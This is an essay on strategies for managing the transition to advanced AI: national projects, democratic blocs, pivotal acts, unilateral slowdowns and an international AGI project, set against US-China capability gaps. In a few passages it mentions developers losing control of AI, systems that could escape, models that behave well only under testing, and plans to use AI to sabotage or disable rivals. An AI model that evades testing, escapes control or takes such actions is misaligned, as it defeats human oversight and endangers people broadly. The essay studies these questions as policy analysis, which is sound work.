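# Unilateral versus multilateral strategies for managing the transition to advanced AI

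## The choice between acting alone and acting together

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI systems go from matching people at some kinds of work to exceeding them at nearly all of it. Companies and governments that expect this transition can plan to manage it unilaterally or multilaterally. One actor can carry out a unilateral strategy without its rivals' agreement, while a multilateral strategy works only if several rivals agree to it and keep to it.

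A company, a state or a closed bloc of allies can pursue a unilateral strategy, meaning one that doesn't depend on the cooperation of its rivals. An alliance of democracies that builds advanced AI together and excludes China has a unilateral strategy, because it needs nothing from China. Three American companies that agree to slow down together have a multilateral one, because each relies on its competitors to slow down too.

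Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, described the American version of the choice as one between "unilateral advantage through a US-led project" and a "multilateral control regime that includes China". The first option had some official support when they wrote. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. For the multilateral option, some researchers had proposed a single international project, and others a worldwide moratorium. Most American policy fit neither option. Katzke and Futerman point out that the main aim in Washington was to keep a general technological advantage over China, which a country can pursue without racing to build the most powerful AI possible.

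### Faster or slower

Both unilateral and multilateral strategies can be fast or slow, although people often associate acting alone with speed and acting together with caution. The programme the Commission recommended would be unilateral and fast. A company that delays its next model until its safeguards are ready, whatever its competitors do, is also acting unilaterally, but more slowly. A multilateral treaty that caps the size of training runs would slow everyone down, while a joint project that pools several countries' chips and researchers might reach a given capability sooner than any member could alone.

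A unilateral strategy can also slow down a rival. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China for this reason, and some developers want it to go further. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had urged tighter controls. Anthropic complained that Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. A company can take this line towards foreign rivals and still favour an agreement with domestic ones, so it makes more sense to apply the label "unilateral" to a plan for dealing with particular rivals than to a whole organisation.

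### How a lead could become power

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might, for example, do better science than any research institute and plan military campaigns better than any general staff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to that level. In present usage, a fast takeoff lasts weeks or months and a slow one lasts years. If AI matched human researchers in January and far surpassed them by April, the takeoff would be fast.

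A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American lead was about four years. That lead did not allow Washington to dictate terms to Moscow, so it was not a decisive strategic advantage, which is a superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. A state would have such an advantage if its AI could find and disable every rival's nuclear weapons before anyone could launch them.

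Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, because gradual improvement would leave other states time to build their own systems and keep up. The new capability would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI instead spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, they argue that the country leading in development might gain no decisive advantage at all.

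So the length of a lead means little until one compares it with the length of the takeoff. Suppose the front-runner is six months ahead. In a takeoff of three months it finishes before its rival has started, and for a while it alone has superintelligence. In a takeoff of five years the two go through the change almost side by side, with the rival half a year behind throughout. (This assumes that the lead stays constant. It could widen if the front-runner's AI speeds up the front-runner's own research.)

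The philosopher Nick Bostrom laid out much of this reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked whether one project could get far enough ahead to shape the future by itself, and said the answer depended on the speed of the takeoff. Two independent projects would be unlikely to go through the takeoff at the same time if it took days or weeks, but several probably would if it took decades. For anything in between, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible. Katzke and Futerman take their definition of superintelligence from the same book and apply the question to rival states.

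### Strategies and outcomes

An outcome is unipolar if one actor ends up holding the power that advanced AI gives, and multipolar if several do. For example, the outcome would be unipolar if one government could overrule all the others, and multipolar if five governments had comparable AI systems and none could coerce the rest. Acting alone can lead to either outcome, and so can acting together.

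| | One centre of power | Several centres of power |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting alone** | A state reaches superintelligence well before its rivals and dictates terms to them. | A state gets there first, but rivals follow within months and keep their deterrents. |
| **Acting together** | Rival states build the only superintelligence in one joint facility, and the body that runs it has no equal. | Rival states agree on limits, inspect one another and each keep AI systems of their own. |

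Bostrom's account already allowed that acting together could lead to a single centre of power. The book calls a world with one decision-maker at the top a "singleton", and Bostrom counted both a democratic world government and a dictatorship as examples. A joint project might divide its votes fairly among its members and still leave outsiders and outvoted members with no other authority to appeal to.

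A national project can also end with power spread out in several ways. Rivals might discover it midway and demand a share in exchange for leaving it alone. The winner might choose to give up its advantage. Or it might use its AI for a single "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI, and otherwise leave the balance between states as it was. Either kind of strategy can also end with nobody in charge if the developers lose control of the AI they built.

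The distinction between outcomes and strategies matters because arguments about one are often mistaken for arguments about the other. Someone who fears concentrated power has reason to ask who would control an international project, since making a project international does not guarantee that power over it will be shared. A person who wants a strong central authority to keep AI safe does not necessarily have reason to prefer a race between nations, because a race between close competitors may well produce no such authority.

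### The actors in December 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also making models. The gaps between them can be roughly measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests. On 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI 169 points each and Google's best 166. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress. By November, two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top places, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*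 (Hong, 2026).

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Charts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from the American think tank SCSP, show the gap narrowing from roughly 26 index points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. By November 2025 it had widened again to about nine.

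Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from four to eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and China is a major producer of them. The average gap in points was eight, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year, but this conversion is approximate because new models arrive in jumps.

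Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the distance between top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These claims conflict less than they seem to with the estimates in months, which are more useful for judging who will reach superintelligence first. SCSP's report compares Claude Fable 5, which scores 163 on Epoch's index, with Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scores 158. Kimi K3's score is only 3 percent lower, but those five points represent about four months at the usual rate of progress.

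The gap also depends on the skill. In hacking and cyber defence, where a lead has direct military uses, the strongest open-weight model is GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. British and American government testers concluded in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 performs significantly below the most recent frontier models. All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company's unreleased models may be further ahead.

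China's AI industry is also less concentrated than that of the United States. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, and a handful of American ones. The food-delivery company Meituan entered the field only in June 2026, and within the month its model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. American planners therefore have no single competitor to watch, and surprises are more likely. An agreement would also have to bind more parties, unless Beijing bound all the Chinese companies itself.

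The American and Chinese governments have legal authority over the companies, data centres and staff on their own territory. Since August 2023, China has required providers of many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The United States can also exert influence beyond its borders through its control over chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

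Early signs suggest the rule could matter. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies' plans, who said that Z.ai's next flagship model was already late. They attributed the delay partly to better American defences against distillation, and said the rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Delays of that size across the Chinese industry would roughly double the present American lead. However, Gul notes that Meituan trained its model entirely on Chinese chips, which is some evidence that the rule may matter less.

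### Three planning questions

An actor in any of these positions has to decide whether to plan only for its preferred outcome or to prepare for several. A government that hopes for a treaty can put all its effort into diplomacy, or it can negotiate while building up its own AI capability in case the talks fail. Preparing for both takes more resources, and the two efforts can conflict. Secrecy, for instance, helps a national project but makes it harder for a negotiating partner to trust the government.

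The choice also depends on how much weight to give scenarios in which one actor pulls ahead very fast. With today's gaps between developers, if a takeoff lasted three months, an American front-runner could complete it before the nearest Chinese developer began, but an American competitor ten weeks behind would enter the takeoff before the front-runner had finished. If the takeoff lasted several years, today's leads would give nobody a decisive advantage through timing alone.

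The remaining question is whether actors should promise in advance to join a shared effort if acting alone fails. Such a promise is called a conditional commitment. For example, a company might promise to merge its work into a joint project if it could not show by a certain date that its most capable models were under control. The promise's trigger is the observable event that brings it into force. The other parties would need a way to verify that the company had kept its word.

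The answers depend on one another, and the speed of takeoff affects the other two. In a slow takeoff, an actor can watch events, change its plan and negotiate a shared effort when it sees the need. In a fast one, there may be no time for this, so backup plans and promises would have to be in place beforehand. But a front-runner would also gain most from breaking its promise in a fast takeoff. A promise to join a shared effort is also worth little if the actor has prepared for only one outcome, because it would have no shared effort ready to join. The promise could also change the odds of a runaway lead, since rivals who believed it would have less reason to race. They would have no reason to slow down if they thought the front-runner would offer to share only after losing.

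## How a strategy of acting alone is meant to work

Most plans for managing the transition alone follow the same steps. One actor gains a lead over everyone else who could build dangerous AI. It spends part of that lead working on safety and building a system it can trust. Then it uses the system to remove the danger the others pose, by disabling their projects, overpowering them or offering them a deal they have no good reason to refuse.

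For this strategy to work, the actor must be ahead of domestic competitors as well as foreign ones. It must also protect its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model, because a rival that steals them erases the lead the same day. The people in charge must be willing to use the lead for safety work, which means delaying the next model while a competitor closes in. Safety researchers must solve their problem in that time, and their tests must distinguish a safe system from one that only behaves well during tests. The final move must then succeed before any competitor catches up, against companies and states that may resist it.

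The safety work and the final move must together take less time than the lead. Estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the American frontier. A six-month pause would use up three quarters of an eight-month lead and all of a four-month one, with two months still to go. A single company has even less time, because its closest American competitor is at most a few months behind. The plan also needs all four steps to succeed. If each had a 70 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would have a 24 percent chance.

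### A single company's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument that one developer would have to act for everyone. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everybody. It also describes what a careful developer would need to achieve, and Yudkowsky did not think anyone was on course to do so.

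The argument starts from the premise that time is limited. Chips are widely available and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading actor could destroy the world, five others could too. If all the powerful actors agreed to hold back, they would only delay the danger, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. A careful developer therefore wouldn't solve the problem by building a modest, harmless system, because a careless one (Yudkowsky's example was Facebook's AI laboratory) could catch up and destroy the world six months later.

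The careful developer must therefore use its AI to stop the others. This is called a pivotal act. *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, a forum discussion of the term, describes it as an act that ends the period of acute risk. Yudkowsky's example was to "burn all GPUs", using nanomachines to find and destroy the world's AI chips. He did not recommend this. The example slightly overestimated how powerful an AI would need to be, and it stood in for real candidates that he considered too politically unacceptable to name.

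A weaker, safer AI could do the job only if it met three conditions at once. It must be so weak that it is harmless even if its goals are wrong. What it does must be strong enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. And it must do something that people cannot do today without AI. Yudkowsky argued that nothing meets all three. The developers who need stopping don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who would stop them. Beating them takes plans that people could not have devised by themselves, and an AI able to devise and carry out such plans is not weak enough to be harmless. A chatbot that improves public debate might well be harmless, but it would not stop a rival laboratory.

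Yudkowsky also did not think that developers could confine a powerful AI to the one task of burning all GPUs. A system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and a system that can build nanomachines to destroy chips can build them for other purposes. Developers also could not train the AI by letting it fail at the real task a thousand times. It would have to learn in safe settings, then work in a dangerous setting unlike any of them and succeed on the first try. Yudkowsky compared such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers have built in properties that keep it stable. Yet he set a low standard for success and would have settled for an AGI that carried out its task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

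The claim that no weak pivotal act exists rests on a failed search for one and a general argument about power, and critics have pointed out that it is hard to prove a negative. But the alternatives people have suggested tend to support Yudkowsky. One sympathiser proposed using AGI to create fast-running digital copies of human brains, so that thousands of copies of the best thinkers could watch the world's AI projects and step in where necessary. This would destroy less property, but an AI that could work out how to emulate a human brain would not be weak. Sabotage is also hard, even with good information. The makers of the computer worm Stuxnet knew exactly which equipment they were attacking, yet it destroyed perhaps only a tenth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to reach nearly every rival's chips, including the spares in storage.

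*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that if the spread of AGI would be fatal, the obvious use for an AGI is to prevent other AGIs from destroying everyone, but that doing this safely is very difficult. The technical governance team at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, now proposes instead an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

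### Critch's objection, and the pivotal process

The researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 against even planning a pivotal act. Critch accepted that AGI could kill everyone, and that some project would probably build an unsafe one if the world let all of them keep running. But Critch did not think it followed that the first developer should shut down the others by force. Critch argued that a company will build other systems with surprising abilities well before it has AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. In Critch's view, the usual case for a pivotal act overlooks this help and assumes that the developers must do everything themselves at the last minute.

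Critch also thought that such a plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. The plan might involve hacking competitors, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running AI-written media campaigns against them or threatening them until they gave in. A company with such a plan needs employees who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and these employees will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders. When some of them leave, news of the plan spreads. Other laboratories then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and to speed up their own work. The plan also sets the company against governments, because it means breaking property law and crossing state borders.

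The institution would also suffer from within. New recruits would not all share the founders' view, and colleagues would suspect one another of planning to defect. A chief executive whose staff are willing to attack other companies for the greater good would have to worry that one of them might leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. If the team did obtain a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use the system before competitors could defend themselves, and might act rashly.

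Critch thought that it would be good for humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but that the teams building AGI should not develop them.

As an alternative, Critch proposed a "pivotal process", in which many actors each bring about part of the same change. Suppose the world needs a defence against rogue AI, consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of pulse devices that shut down any machines running rogue AI. One company using its AGI to impose this defence on everyone would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, several states and companies would design the devices, pass the necessary laws and install the equipment in their own territories. Critch argued that this was a safer and more practical aim, but did not predict that it would succeed.

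Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He thought nobody could tell whether the process was any gentler until Critch explained how this would work, including who would control the devices and what would keep that authority friendly to its citizens. Another commenter thought a Manhattan Project for the technical problem was much more likely to succeed than a pivotal process, and did not expect anyone to come up with a workable process.

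The other main reply concerned delay. One defender of pivotal acts accepted that extra partners, approvals and committees make a careful project less likely to cause a disaster itself. But careful projects are already slower than careless ones, the commenter argued, and if only they take these extra steps, someone else is more likely to build a deadly system first. The commenter also strongly favoured slowing the whole field, but objected to slowing the most careful group when it had AGI and others were about to get it.

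Another reply was that the company's attitude to pivotal acts hardly matters, because a trustworthy AGI would talk its owners out of a pivotal act if it was a mistake and into one if it was necessary. This does not really answer Critch's concern, because the damage to hiring, trust and relations with governments comes before there is any AGI to consult. The reply also leaves out the possibility that a successful process would keep AGI from being built until developers know how to make it safe.

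Much of the dispute is about whether outsiders can see the danger and respond in time. Critch's argument depends on impressive but manageable systems coming first, and on governments acting on them. Events in 2026 give this some support. In January Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that American policymakers had largely rejected seemingly common-sense proposals. In April Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks by itself. By June Amodei reported that many policymakers had become more open to acting, although the policy machinery remained "slow and rickety". So outsiders do respond to demonstrations, but whether they can respond fast enough depends on how much time is left.

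The parties also disagree about how often large problems have a single decisive solution. One sceptic estimated a 2 to 5 percent chance that a planned pivotal act would be what saves the world, and compared AI with a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection. The defender of pivotal acts compared the situation to a lock that only a few specific keys will open. The damage Critch describes may be worth accepting if Yudkowsky is right that disaster is nearly certain without a pivotal act, but probably not if many partial measures can each lower the risk.

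In either case, a company with today's lead of ten weeks would have to finish its safety work and disable every competitor in that time, unless its AI sped up the company's research enough to widen the lead. The pivotal act is therefore mostly a plan for a fast takeoff.

### A national project

A government can gain time by merging its domestic rivals, so that only foreign ones count. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* starts with military power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to meet both of Katzke and Futerman's conditions for a decisive advantage, which are a sudden jump in military capability and the ability to defeat nuclear deterrents.

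Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how a lead in AI could become a decisive military advantage. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI might give as large an advantage as the coalition's lead did in 1991. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

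The Gulf War provides no evidence about overcoming nuclear deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner conjectures that better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might disable missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. All of these would have to work almost perfectly, since a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities.

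Aschenbrenner also values a lead for safety. With a lead of only two months, the United States would race through the most dangerous period without stopping, but with two years it could delay for six months, say, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it trustworthy. In the last step, once the United States is clearly going to win, it offers China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology, because they know they can't win.

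Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a precedent, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons by then and helped draft the treaty, so the episode is poor evidence that a leader can dictate terms to its main rival. The timing of the AI bargain is also a problem, because a rival that expects an offer only after it has lost has a strong reason to attack the project before then.

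*The Project*, a later chapter, gives several reasons why the state should run the project. Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company could keep its model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. Commercial competitors would also find it hard to use the lead to work on safety, because each would have to trust the others to wait. Aschenbrenner also argues that chief executives should not command what may be the most powerful weapon ever made. Aschenbrenner does not expect outright nationalisation. Companies might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner expected this to be under way by 2027 or 2028.

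Government control alone would not make a project secure or careful. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that existing supply chains could put Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices inside the project's data centres. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and moving production to the United States would take years. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposed that Congress create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or block the training of new models. Before each new stage, the project would have to make an affirmative case that continuing was safe, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Whether the project used its lead for safety would depend on rules like these, because without them officials could always find a reason to continue.

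The case for the project also assumes that superintelligence resembles a single weapon. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests it may be more like a general input, "intelligence on tap" that thousands of industries combine with their own tools and knowledge. Governments could then protect their military uses of AI without controlling the whole industry, as they do with other technologies.

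So far, the politics have not gone as Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) found the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. Washington has allowed commercial deals and loosened some export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner predicted it would tighten security. The leading American AI companies were still competing with one another in December 2026.

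### A bloc of democracies

In Amodei's version, the AI companies stay private and a group of allied democracies leads. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) calls this an "entente" strategy. The allies would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that sided with them. *The Adolescence of Technology* puts more weight on the extra time this could give for safety work.

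Amodei considers it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even to slow it substantially. If every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has the means to make them stop. What the democracies can do is to deny their rivals chips and the machines that make them. China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and Amodei expects the critical period to fall within those years. The restrictions would give democracies a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, while common laws restrained the race among their own companies. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might use six months for safety, and conceded that the approach might prove futile. (Amodei has since put forward a plan for pacing the frontier.)

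Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, sets a target of a 12-to-24-month American lead by 2028. It puts the current lead at "at least several months", so the lead would have to grow considerably in under two years. The paper argues that this is possible because China is short of computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Another estimate is that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

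Chinese models are only months behind American ones despite the wide gap in hardware. Anthropic attributes this partly to the talent of Chinese researchers and partly to smuggled chips, computing power rented in other countries and the distillation of American models. In one case, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives a similar account and adds industrial espionage. The strategy depends on smuggling, rented computing power, distillation and espionage being the main reasons that China keeps up. If they are, blocking them could produce the longer lead. If Chinese developers keep up mostly through skill and better algorithms, doing so might add only a few months. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument, since it competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

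In the final step, the leading side uses its advantage to contain its rivals and bargain with them, which is less dramatic than a pivotal act or an ultimatum. Amodei writes that a coalition with predominance in AI could defend itself against autocracies, contain them and limit their abuses. Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, and it expects a strong position to give the United States leverage over China on AI rules and trade. It also believes that safety talks go best when the American lead is large. But a weaker party may refuse to sign an agreement that keeps it weak. *America First* (2026), an essay on slowing AI, points out that Chinese leaders have already spoken publicly against "new historical injustices" in AI.

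The danger would remain even if the bloc contained its rivals. A contained China would still have laboratories and chips, and in Anthropic's own favourable scenario it would match the American systems of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. If those systems were dangerous when used carelessly, containment would have postponed the problem by a year or two, and the bloc would need to have used that time to build strong defences or reach an agreement.

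The physicist Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical preferences. Much depends on whether the lead is long enough for the safety work. A two-year lead is ample if making AI trustworthy takes six months, but if it takes ten years, the bloc will have to choose between deploying a system it can't trust and losing its lead. Amodei admits that taking time over safety is in tension with staying ahead, and proposes slowing down only slightly.

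Amodei also worries about what the winners would do with their power. AI weapons and surveillance need few people to run them, so a leader could use them at home without the cooperation of soldiers and officials who might refuse. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and would put strict oversight on autonomous weapons. A bloc that ignored these limits could remove the foreign danger but create the same danger at home. He also lists AI companies, by implication including Anthropic, among those that could misuse AI to gain power.

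### Leaders who slow down alone

In all these plans the leader stays ahead by moving fast, at least at first. But a leader might also reduce the danger by slowing down, if the countries behind it advance mainly by copying. *America First* makes this case. It points out that some people say both that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down, and that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. If the second claim is right, the first may well be wrong, because slower American progress would slow China too, without any need for a treaty.

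How well this works depends on how fast the followers could go without anything new to copy. Suppose they are seven months of normal progress behind, and the leaders cut their own speed to half. If the followers can keep up the normal pace by themselves, they draw level in 14 months. If they can manage only 70 percent of it, they need 35 months. If they can manage half or less, they never catch up. (This assumes that they do not respond by spending more on their own research.)

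No one has measured that speed. *America First* relies mostly on a few social media posts and another researcher's rough estimate, and calls its argument speculation. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, but that it was "far from the only factor" in how quickly they can follow. *America First* also acknowledges that Chinese laboratories invented techniques that American ones now use. A Chinese company that trains partly on American models' answers could also replace some of them with its own data if the supply ended. The evidence makes it likely that an American slowdown would slow China somewhat, but it does not show that China would stay behind.

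The United States could also keep its companies' best models private instead of slowing their development. Rivals cannot distil a model that they cannot query, so the companies could continue their research and preserve their lead. This would slow rivals but give the leading companies no more time for safety work, since their own systems would improve as fast as before. Some of the danger comes from those private systems, which could escape their developers' control or be stolen.

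This is in tension with the plan for a democratic bloc. If the United States succeeds in cutting off distillation, its lead should grow, but its own pace will have less influence on China's. A government that wanted to set the pace for the whole world would therefore have some reason to let its rivals keep copying its models, while one that mainly wants a buffer would do better to cut them off and then slow down within the resulting lead.

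Some safety rules do not force a trade-off between safety and the US lead in AI. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* observes that the United States can make companies report incidents, or clarify who is liable for harm, without slowing its progress. Limits on publishing research and sharing weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones. The trade-off arises with measures such as strict limits on large training runs, which directly hold back American companies.

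A single company also cannot slow AI development by acting alone, though a country may be able to. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI and Google would soon set the pace, and followers would copy them. Even if the United States acted without China, its leading companies would have to slow down together, either by agreement or because the law required it.

Acting alone could also open negotiations. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States slow its own development and offer China mutual inspections of each other's laboratories. The article argues that China would have a strong incentive to accept if the race had become unstable enough. The American slowdown would then no longer depend on Chinese companies being unable to advance by themselves, because inspectors could check whether they had slowed down too.

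## How a joint strategy is meant to work

A joint plan depends on each member giving something up and being able to check that the others have done the same, whereas a plan to manage the transition alone depends on staying ahead. Under a joint plan, the members may build advanced AI together or agree not to build it. Joint plans also differ in whom they leave out, and one that excludes China is still unilateral towards China.

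### A shared project to build AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill described one such project, with a draft treaty, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He modelled the project on Intelsat, which the United States and a small group of other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, a stricter definition than most.

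Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries and very large companies could buy a stake later. MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, but hopes China would join afterwards. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

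Members give up the right to train the most powerful models on their own. They need the project's approval for any training run that uses more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. That limit is about 50 times the estimated total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Members must also let overseers check that the new model will not be able to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. The project hires one or more companies to build AGI and pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he expects the project to be far enough ahead to slow down, or stop for a few months at a time, once AI starts to improve itself quickly.

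Under the Forethought plan, countries that stay outside the project can buy access to its AI, receive a share of its profits and get a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they must not attack members or carry out large training runs without approval. A country that breaks these conditions loses all AI-related trade with the members. Aschenbrenner proposed making this offer after the race was won, but MacAskill would make it at the start so that a rival would have less reason to attack first.

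Votes would follow investment, with the United States holding 52 percent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Outside countries that keep to the conditions would share 10 percent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, which is MacAskill's answer to the worry that an international body would be too slow. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders.

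The founders' separate say in major decisions could matter from the first day. Until the project sells some of the remaining 23 percent of shares, the United States would own 52 of the 77 percent already held, slightly more than two thirds. If only those shares counted, it could pass major decisions alone unless the other founders could block them. The main text of the Forethought note gives them that power, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

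MacAskill also wants physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project once it has AGI. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. MacAskill is not sure that this is technically possible. Even if it is, a model can run only on chips that hold its weights in usable form, and half those chips would be in the United States. Voting would not help much either, because enforcing the rules counts as a major decision, and the United States could use its 52 percent of the votes to block any penalty against itself.

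A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. MacAskill still prefers the smaller coalition, because he thinks governments are more likely to agree to it. It would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and be less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. He also expects democracies to restrain one another. Each would fear losing power to the others and demand checks, and a leader with dictatorial ambitions would be unlikely to find a majority of like-minded partners. He admits that the membership is unjust to most of the world's population. If excluded, China might also race the coalition or fight it. To get the benefits offered to outsiders, China would have to halt its most advanced training under rules that others had written.

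MacAskill supports the idea only tentatively. He worries that such an unusual arrangement might be bureaucratic and make bad decisions, and that it would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. The United States might also refuse to join. Allies could offer it money, researchers and secure supplies of chips, or threaten to withhold them. But MacAskill thinks it more likely that American leaders will expect AI to matter only about as much as electricity or the internet. They would then have less reason to share control, and allies would be less willing to carry out costly threats. He worked out the details partly so that a plan would exist if political opinion changed suddenly.

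### Chips as a condition of membership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes reaching a similar project in smaller steps. Governments would first require their own companies to assess the risks of a very large training run before starting it and to pass independent tests before releasing the model. An International AI Agency would then set common standards and check that each country enforced them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear materials. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would stop selling large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would pool their largest training runs in one partnership.

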